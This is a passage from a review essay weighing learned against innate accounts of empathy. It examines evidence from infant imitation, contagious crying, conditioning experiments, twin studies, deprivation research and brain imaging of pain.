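The remaining source is *affect mirroring*, in which caregivers imitate a baby's emotional expressions. Heyes cites estimates that Western infants spend about 65% of their waking hours face to face with caregivers, that one partner then matches the other's behavior roughly once a minute, and that in 79% of matches the caregiver is copying the baby. For a baby awake ten hours a day, that is about 300 imitations a day (600 minutes × 0.65 × 0.79). This number is very rough, since the rates come from different studies and cover behavior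 other than emotional expressions. But mothers copy emotional expressions more often than meaningless twitches, and they copy anger and sadness as well as happiness and surprise.

Ray and Heyes (2011), in *Imitation in infancy*, call this kind of argument "wealth of the stimulus". It reverses the "poverty of the stimulus" argument, associated with the linguist Noam Chomsky, that children must be born with certain knowledge because they experience too little to learn it.

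I don't think the imitation rates establish as much wealth as Heyes suggests.

 Learning depends on contingency as well as frequency, and a count of matches per minute leaves out all the times when the caregiver's face did not match. Parents often meet crying with a smile and a soft voice. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a mother looks sad 20% of the time when her baby is distressed and 5% of the time otherwise, and that she smiles soothingly 60% of the time when the baby is distressed and 40% of the time otherwise. Then

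ΔP(sad face) = 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, and ΔP(smile) = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20.

This baby should link distress more strongly to her mother's smile than to her mother's sad face. Similarly, a parent's angry face usually means trouble for the child, so associative learning should often teach children to respond to anger with fear. Learned Matching therefore predicts matching only where a child's experience contained more matches than mismatches, and a proper test would have to measure both.

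Heyes also cites research in which the children of depressed mothers received less mirroring and showed less empathy than other children. This fits her theory, but depressed mothers differ from other mothers in many ways, and they also pass on their genes.

### Predictions that both theories share

Heyes presents Learned Matching as an alternative to Preston and de Waal's perception-action model. In that model, perceiving another's state automatically activates the observer's own representations of that state, and a matching bodily response follows unless something inhibits it. The evolutionary argument for the model is that as parental care became important in early mammals, animals that met distress with distress rather than aggression looked after their young better and were quicker to pick up alarm from their companions.

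Heyes complains that nativists name the genes and brain areas behind empathy without explaining how the mechanism works. Her complaint is fair, because "automatically activates" describes matching but doesn't explain why seeing a wince activates pain rather than amusement. A nativist could fill this gap by proposing, say, an innate detector for cries that connects directly to distress, but that would add something new to the model.

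Several well-known patterns in emotional contagion fit both theories.

| Pattern | Perception-action model | Learned Matching | Does it favor either theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger contagion between familiar individuals | Closeness increases attention and activates richer representations; selection favored responding to kin and allies | Companions have gone through more emotional events together | No |
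| Stronger contagion between similar individuals | Observers can more easily map a similar individual's state onto their own | A similar individual's cries and movements resemble those the observer learned from | No |
| Contagion between species | Possible, especially where the two species express emotion in similar ways | Expected where members of the two species react to the same events together | Only if researchers control for shared experience |
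| Differences between cultures | Some variation in strength, because experience tunes the response | Marked variation in strength and in which emotions are contagious | Potentially, but existing data are a poor test |

De Waal and Preston have treated the familiarity and similarity effects as signs of an adaptation for close relationships. Heyes replies, correctly, that her theory predicts the same effects. An experiment could distinguish the theories by giving a rat two companions for equal amounts of time, one during frightening events and the other only during calm periods. Learned Matching predicts that the rat will catch fear more readily from the companion that went through the frightening events with it. The perception-action model gives less reason to expect a difference.

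In discussing emotional contagion between people and dogs, Heyes points out that the same loud noises startle both and the same visitors please both. But people have bred dogs for thousands of years and may have favored animals that responded to human moods. Comparing pet dogs with dogs that have lived mostly apart from people would be more informative than studying pets alone.

Learned Matching predicts that even animals with little parental care or cooperation should be capable of contagion if they express emotion, perceive others' expressions, learn by association and have experienced their own and others' expressions together. Heyes lists octopuses and their relatives, fish, frogs and reptiles as open cases. If such animals began to catch emotions after the right training, it would be hard to attribute this to an adaptation for parental care. She also counts ants among the species with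 reported contagion, but the work she cites is about rescue behavior, and an ant can rescue another without sharing any feeling.

Many of the animal examples depend on sound rather than sight. Learned Matching explains this by the fact that an animal hears its own calls but cannot see its own face. However, calls also carry in the dark and through undergrowth, so a nativist would expect innate responses to calls to have evolved too.

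Heyes cites a survey of more than 100,000 people in 63 countries that found large differences in empathic concern, with higher scores in collectivist countries. She considers that scale the part of the questionnaire closest to contagion. But people rated their own concern for others, and a person can be very concerned without catching anyone's distress. A better test would compare facial expressions and heart rates between places where parents mirror their babies a lot and places where they rarely do.

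Heyes also cites evidence from physicians. Their brains respond less than other people's to the sight of someone in pain, and the difference appears within 110 milliseconds, probably too soon for deliberate appraisal to cause it. Other research has found that empathy declines during medical training. She reasons that an innate mechanism should have evolved to withstand something as common as exposure to others' pain, whereas a learned association can weaken. This is suggestive, but innate responses also weaken with repetition, as when people stop jumping at a noise they have heard many times.

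### Sixteen trials of the wrong pairing

The most direct evidence for Learned Matching is a 1982 experiment by Englis and colleagues. They used conditioning to change how adults responded to another person's emotions, which they measured through self-reports, facial expressions and bodily responses such as signs of stress. In congruent training, participants had experiences similar to the ones they saw. For example, they felt distress when they saw the other person in distress. In incongruent training, they felt pleasure while they saw the person in distress.

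Congruent training increased empathic responses and incongruent training reduced them. After only 16 incongruent trials, the facial and bodily measures showed either indifference to the other person's emotions or responses that Englis and colleagues called "envious" and "sadistic".

This experiment is good evidence that matching is not fixed in adults, and that the same kind of learning can produce both matching and non-matching responses. It is much weaker evidence about how matching first arose. Learning to enjoy chili peppers, for example, doesn't show that people first had to learn that burning hurts. The participants may also have kept their old response to distress while learning that, in this experiment, another person's distress signaled a good outcome for them. A new association can override an old one without erasing it, as with the finger-training experiments on mirror neurons.

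Even if people learn to match others' emotions, evolution might have made matching links easier to learn than non-matching ones. Heyes says she has found no evidence of such a bias, and cites how quickly participants in the experiment by Englis and colleagues learned to respond in non-matching ways. But a bias would show up as a difference in speed between learning matching and non-matching links, and 16 trials could be slow if matching links take four.

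*Facial expressions of emotion as conditioned stimuli for human autonomic responses* describes an experiment with 26 undergraduates. Some received a shock after seeing a frightened face and others after seeing a happy one. The researchers measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and arousal. Participants learned faster and responded more strongly when the frightened face predicted the shock.

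That looks like the bias Heyes could not find, but there are at least two other explanations. Undergraduates have seen frightened faces accompany frightening events for about twenty years, so the experiment may have added to an association they already had. A frightened face is also a useful warning of danger, even to an observer who doesn't share the fear. Heyes lists as an open question whether animals learn empathic responses faster than counter-empathic ones. The best test would use young animals raised under controlled conditions, because the experimenters would know what the animals had already learned.

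### When another's happiness pays

Since 2018, researchers have looked beyond whether conditioning can change a reaction to somebody's face. For *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a team led by Yi Zhang at the University of Southern California ran four online experiments with 1,500 American adults to test whether people can come to value another person's happiness itself, whatever its outward signs.

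Wachtel describes the procedure in *How the Brain Learns to Care*, an article published by the university. Participants watched a cartoon character go through everyday ups and downs, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bike. After each scene, a number on the screen rose or fell to show the participant's gain or loss. For some participants, the character's happiness predicted gains. For others, the pairing was reversed, so their interests conflicted with the character's.

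The researchers then showed new scenes with the same character and no rewards. Participants who had learned the congruent pairing reported more empathic feelings. They also worked harder for rewards while viewing the character's positive emotions. In the final experiment, participants chose digital gift cards for the character, and choosing a card the character liked sometimes meant losing points. Participants who had learned the congruent pairing more often chose the preferred card despite the loss, or took longer to decide against it. Wachtel describes the effect as "subtle but meaningful".

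The gift-card result matters because participants sacrificed points for the character's happiness. If they had valued that happiness only as a sign of their own winnings, they should have stopped valuing it once it meant losing points. Instead, some of the value they had learned carried over to the happiness itself. Learned Matching is a theory of why observers share feelings, and this result goes further by giving general learning a possible role in prosocial motivation.

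The experiments show that the effect outlived the payments, but not that it would survive years in which the character's happiness brought no reward. If the value is learned through reward prediction error, each happy scene without a payment is a small disappointment, and enough of these should wear the value away. A difference between the congruent and incongruent groups could also arise partly because incongruent training made people colder, and not only because congruent training made them warmer.

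The participants could also already tell that the character was happy, and they had presumably cared about other people before. So the experiments are best read as evidence that shared interests can change how much an adult cares about a particular individual. According to Wachtel, the researchers suggest that this is why empathy often grows in families, classrooms and teams, where one person's success tends to benefit the others. Preston and de Waal would expect the same, because they hold that people respond more to those whose fortunes are tied to their own.

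### Learning to respond more or less

Two brain-imaging projects offer evidence on whether learning can change the anterior insula's response to other people's pain. *How learning shapes the empathic brain* (Hein, Engelmann and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which Swiss men expected painful shocks. On each of 20 trials, another man could give up five Swiss francs to spare the participant, and he did so 15 times. The helper had a typical Balkan name for one group of participants and a typical Swiss name for the other.

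Before they received help, the participants' left anterior insula responded more strongly to the pain of a Swiss man than to the pain of a man of Balkan descent. Help from one Balkan man raised the response to another Balkan man's pain, while help from a Swiss man produced no significant change. Hein and colleagues attribute this to prediction error, because participants expected less from the Balkan man and were more surprised by his help. Brain signals of prediction error in the first five trials accounted for 62.5% of the variation in how much participants changed, but this figure is imprecise because the group had only about 20 people.

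This learning differed from the kind Heyes describes, because the experiment did not pair the participant's own pain with the sight of a Balkan man's pain. If anything, it paired a Balkan man with relief. A statistical analysis suggested that being helped made participants feel more warmly toward the helper, and that this warmth increased their later response to pain. Heyes can explain the result by saying that people pay more attention to those they like, which gives existing learned associations more input. Preston and de Waal can offer much the same explanation with innate associations instead.

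In *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether people adjust their empathy to the reactions of those around them. In the imaging study, 52 women watched videos of people receiving painful electrical stimulation and rated how bad they themselves felt. They also saw ratings that supposedly came from another observer. The experimenters consistently set these ratings above the participant's own earlier ones in one group and below them in the other.

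The participants' ratings moved toward the ones they saw. The change persisted when they watched new people in pain without seeing anyone else's ratings, and activity in the left anterior insula rose or fell accordingly. Two further studies replicated the change in ratings. In a control study, ratings from a computer had a weaker effect, so participants were not just anchoring on high or low numbers.

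Women who had seen strong empathic reactions increased the time they were willing to spend helping the person in pain from 20.8 to 26.1 minutes. Those who had seen weak reactions reported less shared feeling, but their willingness to help did not fall significantly.

Both projects support Heyes's view that experience can strengthen or weaken empathy, and that empathy can spread or decline depending on the social environment. Neither shows how the anterior insula first came to respond to other people's pain. Heyes acknowledged in 2018 that nobody had tested Learned Matching in the insula or the anterior cingulate, and experiments that strengthen or weaken an existing response do not fill that gap. The closest equivalent of the finger-training experiments would pair people's own disgust with the sight of other people's pleasure, and then test whether pleased faces activate the part of the insula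 that responds to disgust.

### An innate drive to mimic, and the problem of helping

Prochazkova and Kret, in *Connecting minds and sharing emotions through mimicry* (2017), offer a more detailed nativist alternative that builds on the perception-action model. In their account, seeing an emotional expression activates some of the brain areas that are active when the observer has that emotion. The observer then mimics the expression, and may also mimic bodily signs such as heart rate and pupil size. Feedback from these changes produces the emotion in the observer. They trace the process to an "innate drive" to mimic others and align with them emotionally, and say learning adds more sophisticated abilities later.

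Blocking people's facial movements, for instance with Botox, made them worse at recognizing others' emotions. This suggests that mimicry helps with recognition, but it doesn't show whether mimicry is innate. A drive to mimic would also not, by itself, let a baby know which of her own muscles produce the expression she sees. In Heyes's account, babies learn this from mirrors and from adults who imitate them.

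The two accounts could be combined. Suppose a child learns which of her movements matches the smile she sees, but the link between smiling and feeling pleased is innate. She would then catch happiness through a learned link followed by an innate one. This would make contagion easier to acquire than Learned Matching implies, because she would not have to learn a separate link for every feeling.

Even if Heyes is right about matching, her theory doesn't explain why anyone helps. Someone who catches another person's distress has a reason to end their own, but walking away can do that too, often with less effort than helping. Heyes assigns the choice to Empathy2, which can lead to comfort or cruelty depending on the person's priorities and what they have learned from past actions. She doesn't say how someone would come to prioritize other people's welfare. The 2025 experiments suggest that this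 could happen between people whose interests have coincided, but they don't explain why someone would care about a stranger whose happiness has never benefited them.

Experiments on adults also cannot settle the narrower question of matching, since every adult has had years of the experience that Learned Matching requires. Robots have learned to match expressions from a caregiver's imitation, which proves that such learning can work, but not that babies rely on it. Better evidence has to come from individuals with little relevant experience, such as rats that have never received a shock. Newborns cry when they hear other newborns cry, and Spaulding and colleagues still take this as a sign of a biological predisposition to share feelings. Heyes thinks those newborns have already learned from the sound of their own crying.

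## What newborns and children show

Newborns have had little time to learn, so they are the natural place to look for an innate response. Both sides agree that if a baby copies a face or catches another baby's distress before she could have learned to, the response must come from her genes. They disagree about whether newborns really do these things, whether a baby who cries along is responding to distress or only to an unpleasant noise, and how much she could already have learned.

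Learning starts before birth. Fetuses begin to hear speech between about the 20th and 24th weeks of pregnancy, according to PsyPost's *Newborn brains respond more strongly to crying than to speech, study finds*, and newborns prefer speech to many other sounds. *Newborns' cry melody is shaped by their native language* compared 30 French newborns with 30 German ones. The French babies' cries tended to have a rising melody and the German babies' a falling one, so the speech around them had apparently already influenced their cries.

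A fetus cannot see faces, and babies hear crying only after they are born, so a newborn has had only hours or days to learn about either. But a baby hears herself whenever she cries, which gives her many chances to learn about crying in even three days.

### Do newborns copy faces?

If newborns could copy facial gestures, it would be a serious problem for the associative account, because they have never seen their own faces. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that young infants do copy them. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes one of their experiments, with infants 12 to 17 days old. An adult showed each infant a blank face for 90 seconds, then stuck out their tongue, opened their mouth or pushed out their lips four times in 15 seconds, and waited 20 seconds for a response. Six students who did not know what the adult had done watched videos of the infants and ranked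 the gestures by how likely the infant was to be imitating each one. The rankings favored the gesture the infant had seen.

That first experiment had only six infants, and at two weeks they had already seen many faces. In 1982 Tiffany Field and colleagues reported that babies only a few days old copied facial expressions of emotion. Their result matters more for empathy, because sticking out a tongue doesn't express any particular feeling.

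The largest study to follow babies over time found no imitation. In *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (2016), Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues tested 106 infants at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. At each visit an experimenter presented 11 models: four facial gestures, two hand gestures, three sounds, and two moving objects that resembled a tongue coming out and a mouth opening. The researchers could therefore test whether infants made each gesture more often after seeing it than after each of the ten other models. Sixty-four infants provided enough data for the main analysis.

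The researchers tested nine gestures at four ages, giving 36 possible cases of imitation. In 14 of them, infants produced the gesture significantly more often in response to the matching model than to at least one of the ten others. No gesture at any age met this standard against all ten. The results depended heavily on the comparison. When the researchers compared the tongue model only with the open mouth, as many earlier studies had, infants seemed to imitate it at one week and again at nine weeks. When they compared it with a happy face instead, the effect disappeared.

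Infants showed especially little sign of copying emotional expressions. They made sad faces equally often whatever they saw, and they made happy faces more often when the experimenter said "mmm" than when she looked happy.

Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018), who defend neonatal imitation, reanalyzed the data in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*. They compared how often infants stuck out their tongues after seeing someone do it with the average across the ten other demonstrations. Infants did it more often after seeing it at every age tested, with effect sizes between 0.24 and 0.40 standard deviations. Of the 40 separate comparisons, 39 went in the direction that imitation predicts. Meltzoff's group also argued that it is unreasonable to demand a significant result against every control. If imitation is real and each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting it, about two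 in ten should still fail to reach significance.

They are right about that, but an average can hide what is causing the difference. Suppose infants stick out their tongues 0.6 times per trial when they see any of the four facial gestures, and 0.4 times when they see or hear any of the other seven models. The average for the ten controls is then

(3 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.4) ÷ 10 = 0.46,

and the tongue model beats it at 0.6, though the infants have copied nothing. The real data look somewhat like this. Over the four ages, the tongue model produced more tongue protrusions than the objects, hands and sounds did, but not significantly more than the open mouth, the happy face or the sad face. Excitement at moving faces cannot be the whole explanation, because the experimenter's face also moved when she made the sounds. There may be a small effect specific to tongues. There is no sign of a general ability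 to copy faces.

Meltzoff and colleagues also listed 11 flaws in the study's design, some of them serious, that could have hidden a real effect. Newborns cannot produce an "ee" sound, so they could hardly imitate one. The infants were shown 11 models in quick succession, some while drowsy, and they saw each gesture for at most 30 seconds, although earlier studies had been much more successful with a minute or longer.

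If methods like these explained the conflicting results, studies that used better methods should find more imitation. Davis, Redshaw and colleagues tested this in *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, a meta-analysis of 336 effect sizes from 26 papers. On average, infants did imitate, with an effect of 0.68 standard deviations. But none of 13 features of method, including the length of the demonstration and the baby's position, explained why some studies found imitation and others didn't. The results did differ by the institution that ran the study, with six of the 16 research groups consistently finding imitation and the other ten not.

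Smaller and less precise studies also reported larger effects, as would be expected if small studies with null results went unpublished. Some results were not available in a form the meta-analysis could use. In a 1992 paper, for example, Meltzoff and Moore described pilot work with 48 infants, who often produced the gesture the previous adult had shown them instead of the current adult's, but they gave no statistics.

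Davis and colleagues are not neutral, since all seven had worked on the 2016 study. They allow that the successful laboratories may do something important that nobody has written down. Even so, it would be strange if social life depended on a skill that appears only in certain laboratories. *Individual differences in neonatal “imitation” fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) also reports that infants who seemed to imitate more as newborns did not later show stronger social skills.

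Young babies also stick out their tongues for reasons other than imitation. *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* (Michon, Zamorano-Abramson and Aboitiz, 2022) describes experiments in which four-week-olds did it as readily when they heard music or saw flashing lights as when they saw someone else do it. Ultrasound images show fetuses making similar mouth movements at about 28 weeks of gestation, with nobody to copy. One proposal is that these movements help prepare the body for breathing and swallowing. The evidence for imitation in newborn monkeys has weakened too. A reanalysis of data from 163 newborn macaques found that they matched tongue and lip movements no more often than chance.

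The best remaining argument for newborn imitation is that the results depend on the babies' age. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* points out that most studies that found no imitation tested babies after the first week of life, while the vast majority of studies of younger babies found it. It would be worth testing hundreds of babies in their first week, using a plan that laboratories on both sides agree on in advance. For now, newborn imitation is too doubtful to count as evidence for an innate matching mechanism. Even if newborns don't imitate, that would not prove that people learn to match feelings.

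### Crying when another baby cries

Contagious crying is a much more reliable effect. Researchers have known since the 1920s that newborns tend to cry when they hear crying. In 1971 Marvin Simner found that three-day-olds cried more in response to another newborn's cry than to white noise, an artificial cry or an older infant's cry. In 1976 Abraham Sagi and Martin Hoffman reported a similar response in babies about a day old and called it "empathic distress". Grace Martin and Russell Clark found in 1982 that newborns also responded more to a newborn's cry than to a chimpanzee's.

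Spaulding and colleagues believe newborns are predisposed to share feelings, in which case white noise would fail to upset them because it isn't a signal of distress. Heyes believes newborns have learned from their own crying, so white noise and chimpanzee cries would bring back less of the distress because they sound less like the baby's own voice.

Heyes thinks two further findings favor her theory. Newborns cry less in response to the cries of infants a few months older than to those of other newborns. Her theory predicts this because older infants sound different, but it would be odd if contagious crying had evolved as a response to others' distress. Simner also had some evidence that babies cried more at recordings of themselves than at other newborns. A learned response should fit a baby's own cry best, but there is no obvious reason why a mechanism for responding to others would.

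Later experiments found instead that newborns reacted more to another baby's cry than to their own. In Martin and Clark's study, calm newborns cried when they heard another newborn's cry but hardly at all when they heard their own, and babies who were already crying tended to stop when they heard their own. Dondi, Simion and Caltran (1999) played 20 awake newborns either their own cry or another baby's. Those who heard the other baby showed distress on their faces more often and for longer, and sucked less during the first minute. Another 20 newborns, tested while asleep, showed a similar but weaker pattern.

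Newborns' weaker response to their own cries can be read by a nativist as evidence that they distinguish themselves from others and reserve their distress for others. Heyes replies that the babies in Martin and Clark's study had produced their "own" cries only about 30 seconds before the test, so the other baby's cry was newer to them. This is plausible, but it makes the comparison much less useful to her. If a stronger response to one's own cry supports Learned Matching and a weaker one is due to novelty, neither result counts against the theory. The older infants' cries are better evidence, though a nativist could say that the response evolved to be strongest for the most helpless babies.

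Learned Matching depends on contingency, so how often a baby hears crying while she is calm should also matter. A baby in a crowded hospital nursery hears a lot of crying unrelated to her own state, while a baby who stays in her mother's room mostly hears herself. Learned Matching therefore predicts more contagious crying in the baby in her mother's room, at least if both have cried equally often. If the response is innate, the only reason to expect that difference is that the nursery baby might get used to the noise. None of the experiments above tested this, although it would be fairly easy to do in hospitals.

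### Distress or just a horrible noise

Both explanations assume that the baby is reacting to crying as a sign of distress. Ruffman, Lorimer and Scarf (2017), in *Do Infants Really Experience Emotional Contagion?*, argue that she may only dislike the sound, much as adults dislike fingernails on a blackboard. White noise is a poor control for this because it isn't nearly as unpleasant. The classic recordings also lasted four to six minutes, and many babies became upset only after two or three, so they could well have been exhausted by the noise.

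In *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos*, Ruffman, Then and colleagues (2019) showed 52 toddlers and 61 adults videos of an infant crying, laughing or babbling, and of a neutral infant with white noise. Adults looked saddest during the crying. Toddlers looked slightly sad during it, but no sadder than during the white noise. If newborns catch distress from crying, it is surprising that two-year-olds show so little of it.

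The best evidence against the noise explanation comes from a bigger study of younger children. In *Contagious Crying Revisited*, Vreden, Renner and colleagues tested 313 infants aged 10 to 11 months in a Ugandan city, a rural part of Uganda and the northeast of England. Each infant heard a minute of crying and, in a separate trial, a minute of laughing, babbling or a siren whose volume rose and fell like a cry. The researchers rated the infants' emotional expressions from 0 to 3 and used a thermal camera to measure their nose temperature, which changes with emotional arousal.

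Infants reacted more negatively to crying than to the siren, though only by 0.16 points. For crying, the largest change in their nose temperature was 0.24 degrees greater than for the siren and 0.12 degrees greater than for babbling. So the infants were probably responding to more than an unpleasant noise. But hearing laughter changed their temperature about as much as hearing crying did, so the camera detected excitement, not distress in particular. The siren matched the crying only in how its volume rose and fell, and a cry could be unpleasant in other ways.

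Vreden's team expected Ugandan infants to show less emotion than English infants, because their mothers tend to prefer calm babies, but to react just as strongly inside. Instead, the team found no difference in behavior between the sites, and larger temperature changes in England than at either Ugandan site. This pattern is hard to explain on any theory, but it does show that the behavioral response is not peculiar to Western babies.

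This study makes genuine contagion in the first year more likely, but it adds no evidence about newborns. It also provides little evidence about where the response came from, because a ten-month-old has heard herself cry for ten months. One possible test is to study infants who are born deaf and later receive cochlear implants. They have felt plenty of distress without hearing themselves cry, so Learned Matching predicts that crying should not upset them at first, though other meaningful sounds might not affect them at first either.

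### Early concern

A baby who cries when another baby cries does nothing to help the other baby. On the standard account, she cannot feel concern until her second year, when she begins to understand that the distress is someone else's. Spaulding and colleagues describe research that fits this account. Between 13 and 24 months, children show more and more concern for a distressed adult and less distress of their own. Toddlers who recognize themselves in a mirror also tend to respond more to other people's distress.

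Ronit Roth-Hanania, Maayan Davidov and Carolyn Zahn-Waxler challenged this timetable in 2011 by following infants from 8 to 16 months. At 8 months, the infants already showed moderate signs of concern, such as a worried expression. They also seemed to be trying to work out what was wrong. They seldom became upset themselves, and seldom tried to help until after their first birthday. In 2021 Davidov and colleagues reported signs of concern at only three months. If concern is present that early, it does not have to develop out of contagious crying.

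A three-month-old's worried face is hard to interpret. She might be puzzled or just paying close attention, and an adult who expects to see concern may find it. In other studies, young children seem much less caring. In an experiment that Spaulding and colleagues describe, 12-month-olds were neither interested in nor concerned about a crying child, while two-year-olds showed far more sympathy. *The typical and atypical development of empathy* reports that toddlers under three mostly ignored a crying classmate. Children may care about their mothers, or about an adult who convincingly pretends to be in pain, well before they care about other children.

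Children may be late to help people who are upset partly because helping them is difficult. One-year-olds readily help an adult with practical tasks but have great trouble knowing what to do when the adult is sad. That is a problem with mentalizing, and a child who has it could still want the adult to feel better, so not helping is weak evidence that a child lacks concern. The earlier concern appears, the less time there was to learn it, but even three-month-olds have spent many hours with people who comfort them and whose moods affect what happens next.

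### Do babies prefer helpers?

For years the most famous evidence of an innate moral sense was a 2007 experiment in which Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants wooden shapes with eyes. One shape tried to climb a hill, a second pushed it up, and a third pushed it back down. Given a choice between the last two, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants showed no such preference when the object on the hill had no eyes and did not move by itself, so they were apparently not just choosing upward motion.

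Later attempts to repeat this had mixed results. ManyBabies, an international network of infant laboratories, therefore ran a replication in 37 laboratories on five continents, with a plan published in advance. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported the results in 2024. Of the 1,018 infants tested, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, 567 provided usable data. In the social version, 49.34% of the infants chose the helper. In the version with an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the shape that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from 50%, or from the other.

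| Study | Infants in the social version | Share choosing the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) | 28 | 93% |
| ManyBabies (2024) | About half of 567 | 49% |

The original result was probably a large overestimate at best. The replication used videos instead of a live puppet show, and babies may find videos harder to follow, but that change should not make an effect of 93% disappear completely. The preference may still appear later or in other situations.

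Even if six-month-olds did prefer helpers, that would not settle much about whether empathy is innate. By that age, infants have been picked up and fed for long enough that they could have learned that helpful individuals are good to be near. Liking a helper is also different from caring about the one who needs help. For example, someone may like a generous colleague only because they hope to benefit.

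### What twins can and cannot show

Twin studies approach the question from a different direction. Identical twins share essentially all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so if genes matter, identical twins should be more alike. A simple estimate of heritability is

h² = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal),

where each r is the correlation between twins. If identical twins' empathy scores correlated at 0.50 and fraternal twins' at 0.26, heritability would be 2 × 0.24 = 48%. That is about the figure from the 2020 meta-analysis for emotional empathy. The estimate for cognitive empathy was 27%.

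These figures don't necessarily apply to babies. In a 2008 study of 409 pairs of twins, Ariel Knafo and colleagues found that between 14 and 36 months of age, the influence of genes on differences in empathy grew, while the influence of the twins' shared environment shrank. This seems to fit poorly with a mechanism that is complete at birth and that experience gradually weakens, but it doesn't rule out an innate mechanism, since genes can take effect late.

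A more basic problem is that a learned link can produce heritable differences. Suppose the strength of a person's contagion is

C = a × w,

where *a* is how emotional they are in general and *w* is the link from other people's distress to their own. Let *a* be entirely inherited and *w* entirely learned, and let everyone have similar experiences, so that *w* = 0.5 for all of them. A placid person with *a* = 2 then has a contagion score of 1, and an excitable person with *a* = 4 has a score of 2. All of the difference between them is genetic, although neither inherited any link between another's distress and their own.

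Suppose instead that they had grown up somewhere that taught them to enjoy others' distress, so that *w* = −0.5. The excitable person would gloat more. Genes that make people respond strongly do not determine whether the response matches the other person's emotion. To show that the match itself is inherited, a twin study would have to measure whether people respond to distress with distress or with pleasure, separately from how strongly they respond and how well they read emotions. Existing studies don't separate these, and Heyes points out that the evidence for genes involved in the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin doesn't either.

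Work on DNA has the same limitation. The 2018 genome-wide study by Varun Warrier and colleagues put heritability at 11%, but it used the Empathy Quotient, a questionnaire that asks about social skill and understanding as well as shared feeling. A high score could therefore come from being good at conversation. With bigger samples, researchers will probably identify particular genetic variants, but they still couldn't tell from this questionnaire what those variants do.

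### Depressed mothers and Romanian orphanages

*The typical and atypical development of empathy* cites evidence that depressed mothers' babies already react less to other infants' crying as newborns, when they have hardly had time to miss out on mirroring. Genes or conditions in the womb seem more likely to explain a difference that early, so Heyes may be wrong to attribute these children's lower empathy to a lack of mirroring.

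Severe deprivation offers a stronger test. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project studied 136 young children living in Romanian institutions, where a few staff looked after many children and had little time to respond to any of them. Researchers randomly chose half to move to foster families. Without random assignment, the children who left the institutions might have been healthier or more sociable to begin with.

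Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues reported in 2015 on these children at about age 12. They measured callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt and little concern for other people's feelings. Children with a history of institutional care had more of these traits than children who had never lived in an institution. Boys whom the researchers had assigned to foster care had fewer of them than boys who had stayed in ordinary care, but girls showed no such benefit. The boys' improvement seemed to depend on how well their caregivers responded to distress, not on the caregivers' general warmth.

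This is good evidence that care affects whether children come to be concerned about others. It fits Heyes's emphasis on how caregivers respond to a child's emotions, although comforting a distressed child is not the same as imitating their distress. It is also compatible with an innate mechanism that needs normal care to develop. A kitten that spends its first months with one eye covered will see poorly with that eye for life, but this isn't taken as evidence that cats learn to see by association. Callous traits also mostly reflect a lack of prosocial motivation, and a boy could catch his classmates' distress and still not care what happens to them.

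Deprived children could still help to settle whether matching is learned. A baby in an understaffed institution sees few adults imitate her face, but she hears herself cry as often as other babies do, and probably more often. Learned Matching predicts that she will catch distress from the sound of crying but be much slower to catch it from a sad face. If she catches distress equally well from both, she either had another source of matching experience or didn't need any.

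## What brain scans and brain damage show

Brain scans look like more direct evidence of what people feel than a baby's cry, because they can show whether someone uses the same brain regions when she watches another person in pain as when she is in pain herself. Studies of brain damage can show whether people need those regions to empathize. But nearly all of this research is on adults, who have had decades to learn, so it is much more useful for distinguishing the components of empathy than for explaining where they came from.

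### Overlap in the scanner

Much of the later work builds on *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004), by Tania Singer and colleagues. Volunteers lay in a scanner with a loved one in the same room. Sometimes they received a painful shock, and sometimes a signal indicated that their loved one was receiving one. The anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex responded in both cases, and more strongly in volunteers with higher empathy scores. The sensorimotor cortex and the back of the insula responded only to the volunteer's own pain. Singer's group concluded that people share the unpleasantness of someone else's pain but not the bodily sensation.

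The overlap in brain activity between feeling pain and watching others in pain is well established, but what it means is much less clear. *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing* (2020), a meta-analysis, pooled scans of 1,112 people and found that watching others in pain consistently activates the anterior insula and the middle part of the cingulate cortex.

A scanner measures changes in blood flow, not the firing of individual cells. Each voxel, the smallest cube of brain it can resolve, contains thousands of neurons or more, so different cells in the same voxel could respond to my pain and to yours. For this reason, Carrillo, Han and colleagues recorded single cells in rats for *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (2019).

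Averaging activity over a whole brain region can hide differences between feeling pain and seeing someone else in pain. Suppose a region has four voxels, and their activity is (3, 1, 3, 1) when a woman is in pain and (1, 3, 1, 3) when she watches someone else in pain. The average is 2 both times, so an analysis of the average would show a perfect overlap, even though the voxels most active in one case are the least active in the other.

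Even if the same cells respond, they may not be responding to pain. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) point out in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* that the anterior insula and the upper part of the anterior cingulate were among the most frequently active regions in more than 3,500 imaging studies covering all kinds of tasks. Both areas respond to events that matter or demand attention, such as a loved one receiving a shock.

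### Two patterns for pain

Krishnan's team therefore looked for detailed patterns of activity that rose and fell with the amount of pain. They applied heat of 46, 47 or 48°C to the forearms and feet of 28 people. They also showed them photographs of injured hands and feet and asked them to imagine the injuries happening to themselves.

One pattern, developed in earlier research to track physical pain, distinguished the most intense heat from the least intense in every participant. With the photographs, it identified the worse injuries in only 32% of participants, which did not differ significantly from chance. The team then trained a second pattern on the photographs, which distinguished the worst injuries from the mildest in every participant. Its 64% success rate with heat was not significantly better than chance. The physical pain pattern relied heavily on the anterior insula and the cingulate,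 while the pattern for other people's pain relied on the amygdala and areas involved in mentalizing.

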